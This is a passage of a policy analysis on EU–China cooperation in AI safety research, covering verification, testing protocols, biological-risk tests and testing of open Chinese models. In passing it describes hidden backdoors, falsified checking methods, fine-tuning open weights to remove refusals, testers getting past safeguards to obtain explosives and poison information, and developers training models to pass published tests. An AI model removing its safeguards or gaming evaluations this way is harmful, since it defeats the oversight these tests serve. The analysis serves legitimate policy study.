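The paper covers three kinds of risk. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities, either everywhere or mainly in the rival country, and the paper rates these two outcomes separately. Joint work could also expose sensitive information. For example, researchers estimating how much damage an AI agent could do to a power grid need to know where the grid is weak. Finally, a partner could use joint work to cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

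Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common format for reporting accidents. Infrastructure means shared tools and computers. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives chances for harm |
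|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification does well under the rules because researchers check an existing claim, so the partners can agree beforehand on what the check may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

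Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model only on a declared set of data. The developer could save a copy of the model at regular points, dividing the training into 200 stretches, and record the data used in each. An inspector would repeat some stretches, chosen at random, and compare each result with the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified ten stretches, an inspector who repeated 40 would catch at least one about nine times out of ten.

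The inspector would see some of the developer's data and code, which a company may consider its most valuable secrets. Researchers are experimenting with cryptographic proofs that could confirm the developer's claim without revealing the data. A dishonest partner might also build a flaw into the checking method to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

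Protocols get the lowest rating for every risk because the partners write down what both already know, without giving each other access to their models. Governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to promote their own interests, but Bucknall and colleagues regard Chinese misuse of the standards process as the exception.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety tests can also be used to train a harmful system. Evaluations are risky because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to find the worst it can do, and their techniques may improve the model in general. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raises its scores on many tasks, and some reasoning models now receive this as a standing instruction. Even so, Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals against joint work on infrastructure or evaluations.

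### How well the ratings fit Europe

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Two of the paper's authors work at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues, so they have a professional interest in cooperation. The paper also cites the forum's Venice meeting to show that experts see verification as a promising subject.

The case study is about the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Unlike American laboratories, few European ones have a lead to lose. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has suggested that Europe should not try to win the race for the most advanced AI. A European team would therefore probably reveal less about building such systems than an American team would, and might learn more from its Chinese partner.

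However, European institutions also hold other organisations' secrets. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If details of these models reached China through a joint project, the companies might withdraw that access and the US government would object.

Bucknall and colleagues also state that they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their ratings are of limited use to a funder. Protocols are safe partly for the same reason that they add little new knowledge, and a funder who looked only at risk would choose the projects that teach the partners least. Methods for verifying computing power would be most useful if the EU and China had agreed to limit the training of advanced AI, but they have not.

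Benefits can justify sharing even military technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The trained model may refuse more dangerous requests, but it is also more useful for ordinary work.

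*Safetywashing* (2024) reports a related problem with the tests. Across dozens of chat models, scores on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A joint project could therefore report better safety scores just by building a stronger model. The partners could reduce this problem by choosing tests on which stronger models do not automatically do better. The correlation does not prove that safety research speeds up AI development.

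### A Cluster 4 project with a Beijing university

Suppose a Dutch university, a German car-parts company and a Polish institute apply for a Research and Innovation Action in Cluster 4. They want to make image recognition more robust, so that a car still detects a pedestrian in fog or recognises a stop sign covered in stickers. Tsinghua University would join as an associated partner, pay its own costs and help design the tests.

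Tsinghua cannot join, even without funding, unless the Commission grants an exception. Beihang University could not get an exception because it is one of the Seven Sons.

Even with an exception, projects that involve sensitive information need a security appraisal before the European Commission authorises funding, according to its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027*. A collection of working attacks on image recognition might count as sensitive.

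Bucknall and colleagues do not rate robustness as a separate area. By their reasoning it should be riskier than evaluation, because the partners improve the software as well as test it. Methods that help a car see through fog could help a drone find a vehicle in bad weather. The most likely leak, though, is of the German company's unpublished code, which the Tsinghua team might need to test its own ideas.

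The partners could reduce the risk by working only on formal verification, meaning mathematical proofs of how a system behaves. They might try to prove that a network's answer stays the same under any change to an image that alters no pixel's brightness by more than 1 percent. Such a project would need little or no company code, but current methods are too weak for chatbots, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

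Tsinghua would still be ineligible. The Commission's case for excluding it is reasonable for the car project and much weaker for a proof about a small public network, but the same rule covers both. The partners could discuss standards for robust AI in a Coordination and Support Action, which Tsinghua could usually join, but they would have to do the experiments elsewhere.

### An unfunded paper on evaluation methods

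The law is much more permissive if the researchers do not need a grant. A computer scientist in Delft and a colleague at Tsinghua could use their normal working hours to write a paper on whether benchmark scores are reliable.

Models have often seen some of the test questions in training, which is a problem because it can inflate their scores. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of 1,000 questions correctly but has seen 300 of them. If it gets 95 percent of those 300 right, its score on the other 700 is only about 74 percent. The two researchers could estimate this effect by each writing new questions, keeping them secret until the test, and comparing models' scores on them with their scores on the old benchmark.

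Horizon Europe's rules do not apply to this paper, and export controls are unlikely to restrict a general method intended for publication. The universities decide whether to allow the work, and Dutch universities have different policies. In December 2025, Eindhoven University of Technology adopted a policy that requires researchers to end their work with the Seven Sons and some other Chinese universities, according to Punt's *TU Eindhoven verbreekt samenwerking met Chinese universiteiten vanwege banden met leger* (2026).

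Maastricht University has also cut its ties with the Seven Sons. Other Dutch universities say they are careful but do not want to ban such work for now, according to Advalvas' *Samenwerking met Chinese universiteiten opnieuw onder vuur*. Tsinghua is not one of the Seven Sons, so the Delft researcher could probably go ahead. A colleague in Eindhoven would first have to check whether Tsinghua is among the other universities covered by the policy.

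Bucknall and colleagues consider research on the theory of evaluation less likely to expose sensitive information than tests of particular dangerous abilities. The most likely leak is an unpublished technique for improving a model's performance, which researchers can avoid by using standard instructions. They can also test on school mathematics instead of cyberattacks, because questions seen in training inflate scores on both in the same way.

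The two researchers would have less guidance on harder subjects. Vox magazine reported in November 2026 that Dutch universities had asked the government to explain more clearly what counts as dual-use research. If the two wanted to study backdoors next, the Delft university might refuse simply because nobody could tell it whether the work was dual-use.

### A testing protocol between the AI Office and a Chinese institute

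The EU AI Office and a Chinese institute could also agree on how to test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Their protocol might specify the number of requests, the languages, whether testers may rephrase a refused request, and who judges the answers.

The number of requests and the definition of a dangerous answer both affect the results. With 1,000 requests per model, testers cannot reliably tell a model that gives dangerous answers 3 percent of the time from one that does so 4 percent of the time. With 10,000 they usually can. If one side counts only complete instructions as dangerous and the other also counts useful hints, their percentages are not comparable.

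The protocol would need no grant, and a document based on public knowledge would normally need no export licence. It is less clear who could agree to it for the EU. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which cannot always sign even non-binding documents alone. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding addendum to a memorandum with Switzerland, because the Council had not approved it first. A purely technical note might not need approval, but national governments would probably want to read any note agreed with China.

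The natural Chinese partner is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main function at the time was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other safety institutes. It did not appear to be set up to test models itself. The association could therefore approve the text, but a Chinese laboratory would have to carry out the tests.

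The Shanghai AI Laboratory could do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the laboratory's risk tests increasingly resemble American and British ones and use some of the same methods, so part of a common protocol may already exist in practice. But the paper finds that Chinese developers had not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities, so an agreement with the laboratory would not mean that companies followed the protocol.

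The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is another possible partner because it has published voluntary safety commitments that Chinese developers have signed. In July 2026 its president, Yu Xiaohui, described broad prospects for cooperation on AI to an audience in Brussels that included EU officials, according to the Mission of China to the EU (2026). But the academy belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Although the Commission excludes only the ministry's universities from all of Horizon Europe, it would still find the academy hard to defend as a partner.

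Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the law. In summer 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The news service Rapporteur reported in October that Beijing had offered the Commission a place in it. According to Interfax, a Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission had received an official invitation and said the EU already worked on AI risks with like-minded partners. Both accounts could be true if the offer was informal.

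No EU country belongs to WAICO, and the United States was preparing to warn members of Pax Silica, its own technology group, that they could not belong to both, according to the Cypriot news site Philenews. The Commission signed up to Pax Silica for the whole EU in summer 2026. A testing protocol is a far smaller step than joining a Chinese-led organisation, but Washington might still object.

The Commission might therefore prefer a setting with more countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names risk-management standards, certain verification mechanisms and risk evaluations as areas where rivals can benefit from cooperation. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for customers. It cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, although they rated evaluations as one of the harder areas for cooperation.

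The protocol itself would reveal little. The greater danger is that AI Office staff accidentally disclose what they know about particular companies. Agence Europe reports that since August 2026 the office has been able to require information from developers and, where necessary, access to their models, and that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. With so few specialists, the same people may discuss the protocol with China and read confidential reports from European and American companies. They should work only from public material.

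Publishing the protocol would also let developers train their models to pass the tests it describes. The two sides could publish the procedure but write new questions for each round.

### Shared tests for dangerous biological knowledge

Europe and China would both benefit from joint tests of whether AI can help someone make a pathogen. Testers can ask a model factual questions, have specialists try to get instructions from it, or run an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The difference in their results shows how much the model helps.

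Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as a moderate risk for exposing sensitive information, largely because of fields like this one. A good set of questions could reveal which steps specialists find difficult, and the answers could reveal how to get past them.

Sharing overall scores would usually need no export licence, but sharing detailed questions and answers might, and the national export authority would decide. The exemption for public information does not help much, because responsible researchers would not publish such material, and withholding it makes them more likely to need a licence to share it.

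A European team and a Chinese team could avoid sharing test questions by each writing their own, running them on the same publicly available model, and exchanging only the percentage of dangerous answers. If the Europeans found 12 percent and the Chinese 30 percent, they would know their tests differed, but they might have to show each other the questions to find out why.

Secure testing environments that keep the test data private could solve part of this problem, and Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes. In one design, the model's owner and the tester each load encrypted material into a sealed part of a computer, which releases only the score. Both sides would still have to trust the chip's maker and check that the software did not also record the questions.

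The safest version of this project is therefore an exchange of scores and general advice on testing, without a shared bank of questions. Governments would be better placed than universities to run it, because they already have staff with security clearance and rules for handling secret material. The EU and China do not currently trust each other enough to do more than that, and a leak could do more harm than the joint tests would prevent.

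### A Chinese doctoral researcher in a Dutch safety group

Suppose a graduate of Fudan University in Shanghai applies for a four-year doctoral post in the Netherlands, in a group that develops software to monitor AI agents and stop them when they try something forbidden. She has no degree from any of the Seven Sons universities and no Chinese government scholarship.

The university could hire her without state screening, because the state's screening scheme is still only a plan. Meanwhile, education minister Rianne Letschert is giving institutions €80 million over five years for their own security measures, including conversations with new employees, according to Punt. Eindhoven already screens researchers who come to work there.

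The universities told Vox magazine that they would rather take this responsibility themselves than follow strict rules that do not work in practice. They also argue that some universities face more risk than others.

Her subject is one of the safer ones. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on testing supervision software does not seem to carry the same risks as direct tests of AI models. But over four years she would also attend the group's meetings, use its computers and see her colleagues' unfinished work. The most likely leak is practical knowledge, such as which attacks failed and why. She could take it to her next job in any country, which is an ordinary result of doctoral training.

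As an employee of the Dutch university, she could work on the Cluster 4 project that Tsinghua cannot join, and could see some of the code that the exclusion is meant to protect. The university could discipline her for misusing it, which it could not do to a professor in Beijing. This is a real safeguard while she works there, but it becomes weak after she returns to China.

Any limits on access should apply to the whole group, regardless of nationality. If an AI company later offered the group early access to an unreleased model, the company could restrict which researchers used it. Before hiring her, the group should determine whether she could still finish her thesis without that access.

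Hiring her also has a long-term benefit that the ratings leave out. If she later works at a Chinese university, her Dutch supervisor would have a trusted co-author there for the kind of unfunded paper that the rules allow.

### Testing Chinese models without a Chinese partner

Europeans can do much of this testing alone, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, subject to the licence. LB.ua, citing Politico, reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre is comparing Chinese models with American and European ones on its own secure computers. The Centre has not negotiated special access with the Chinese developers. ENISA is also testing several Chinese models.

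European companies already use these models, which makes the tests more urgent. The German search engine Ecosia recently replaced models from the French company Mistral with open models, including the Chinese Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială*. Ecosia's chief executive said Mistral was a year behind its competitors.

The European Commission announced in July 2026 that the Joint Research Centre and ENISA will also build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, including in simulated environments. Separately, the Commission plans a call to set up an EU capacity for evaluating the cyber abilities of advanced models. The capacity should start work in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse while leveraging its potential*.

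Researchers can run tests on open weights that they cannot run through a developer's website. They can send a model dangerous requests, retrain it briefly so that it stops refusing, and send the requests again. The first result shows only how well the model's refusals work, while the second shows what the model can do without them. Both results matter because users can easily remove safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, makes this point in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* and adds that developers cannot recall a model once they have released the weights.

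The China Media Project, a research group, found that several Chinese models gave information on explosives and poisons when independent testers got around their safeguards, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*. Developers who built on Chinese models also struggled to remove built-in political messaging. The project specialises in Chinese media, so it is a better authority on the messaging than on how dangerous the information about poisons was.

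European researchers who test a model alone cannot see its training data or the developer's internal tests, and cannot make the developer fix what they find. A downloaded model may also behave differently from the same company's online chatbot, which can have extra filters. Chinese developers also keep some models closed. If they sell these in the EU, the AI Office may be able to demand access under the EU's AI law, but this is unlikely to produce the open discussion that a research partner could offer.

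As a small step towards cooperation, the Joint Research Centre could publish its test methods and scores, then invite a Chinese laboratory to repeat the tests on the same public models. Neither side would have to share unpublished code. The Commission funds the centre's own activities through a separate work programme, so the general ban on Chinese organisations in Horizon Europe does not apply to them.

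### Verdicts

The table assumes that the Chinese partner is not one of the Seven Sons and that the researchers do not exchange material on the export control list without a licence.

| Project | Is it allowed? | Who decides | Most likely leak | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 4 project on robust AI, with Tsinghua as associated partner | No, unless the Commission grants an exception | The Commission | A company's unpublished code | Not realistic now; formal verification would deserve an exception |
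| Unfunded paper on evaluation methods | Yes, in most cases | The researchers and their universities | Techniques for improving a model's performance | Go ahead, using harmless test questions |
| Testing protocol between the AI Office and a Chinese institute | Probably, but national governments may have to approve it | The Commission, perhaps with the Council, and the Chinese government | Confidential information from AI companies | Worth trying, preferably with other countries |
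| Tests for dangerous biological knowledge | Scores usually; detailed questions may need a licence | Export authorities and the two governments | Questions and answers that would help an attacker | Exchange scores and general methods only |
| Chinese doctoral researcher in a Dutch safety group | Yes, after the university's own checks | The university; perhaps the state later | Unpublished work and practical experience | Hire, with access limits that apply to the whole group |
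| European tests of public Chinese models | Yes, subject to the model's licence | The European laboratory | Published methods that developers could train against | Start now and publish the results that are safe to share |
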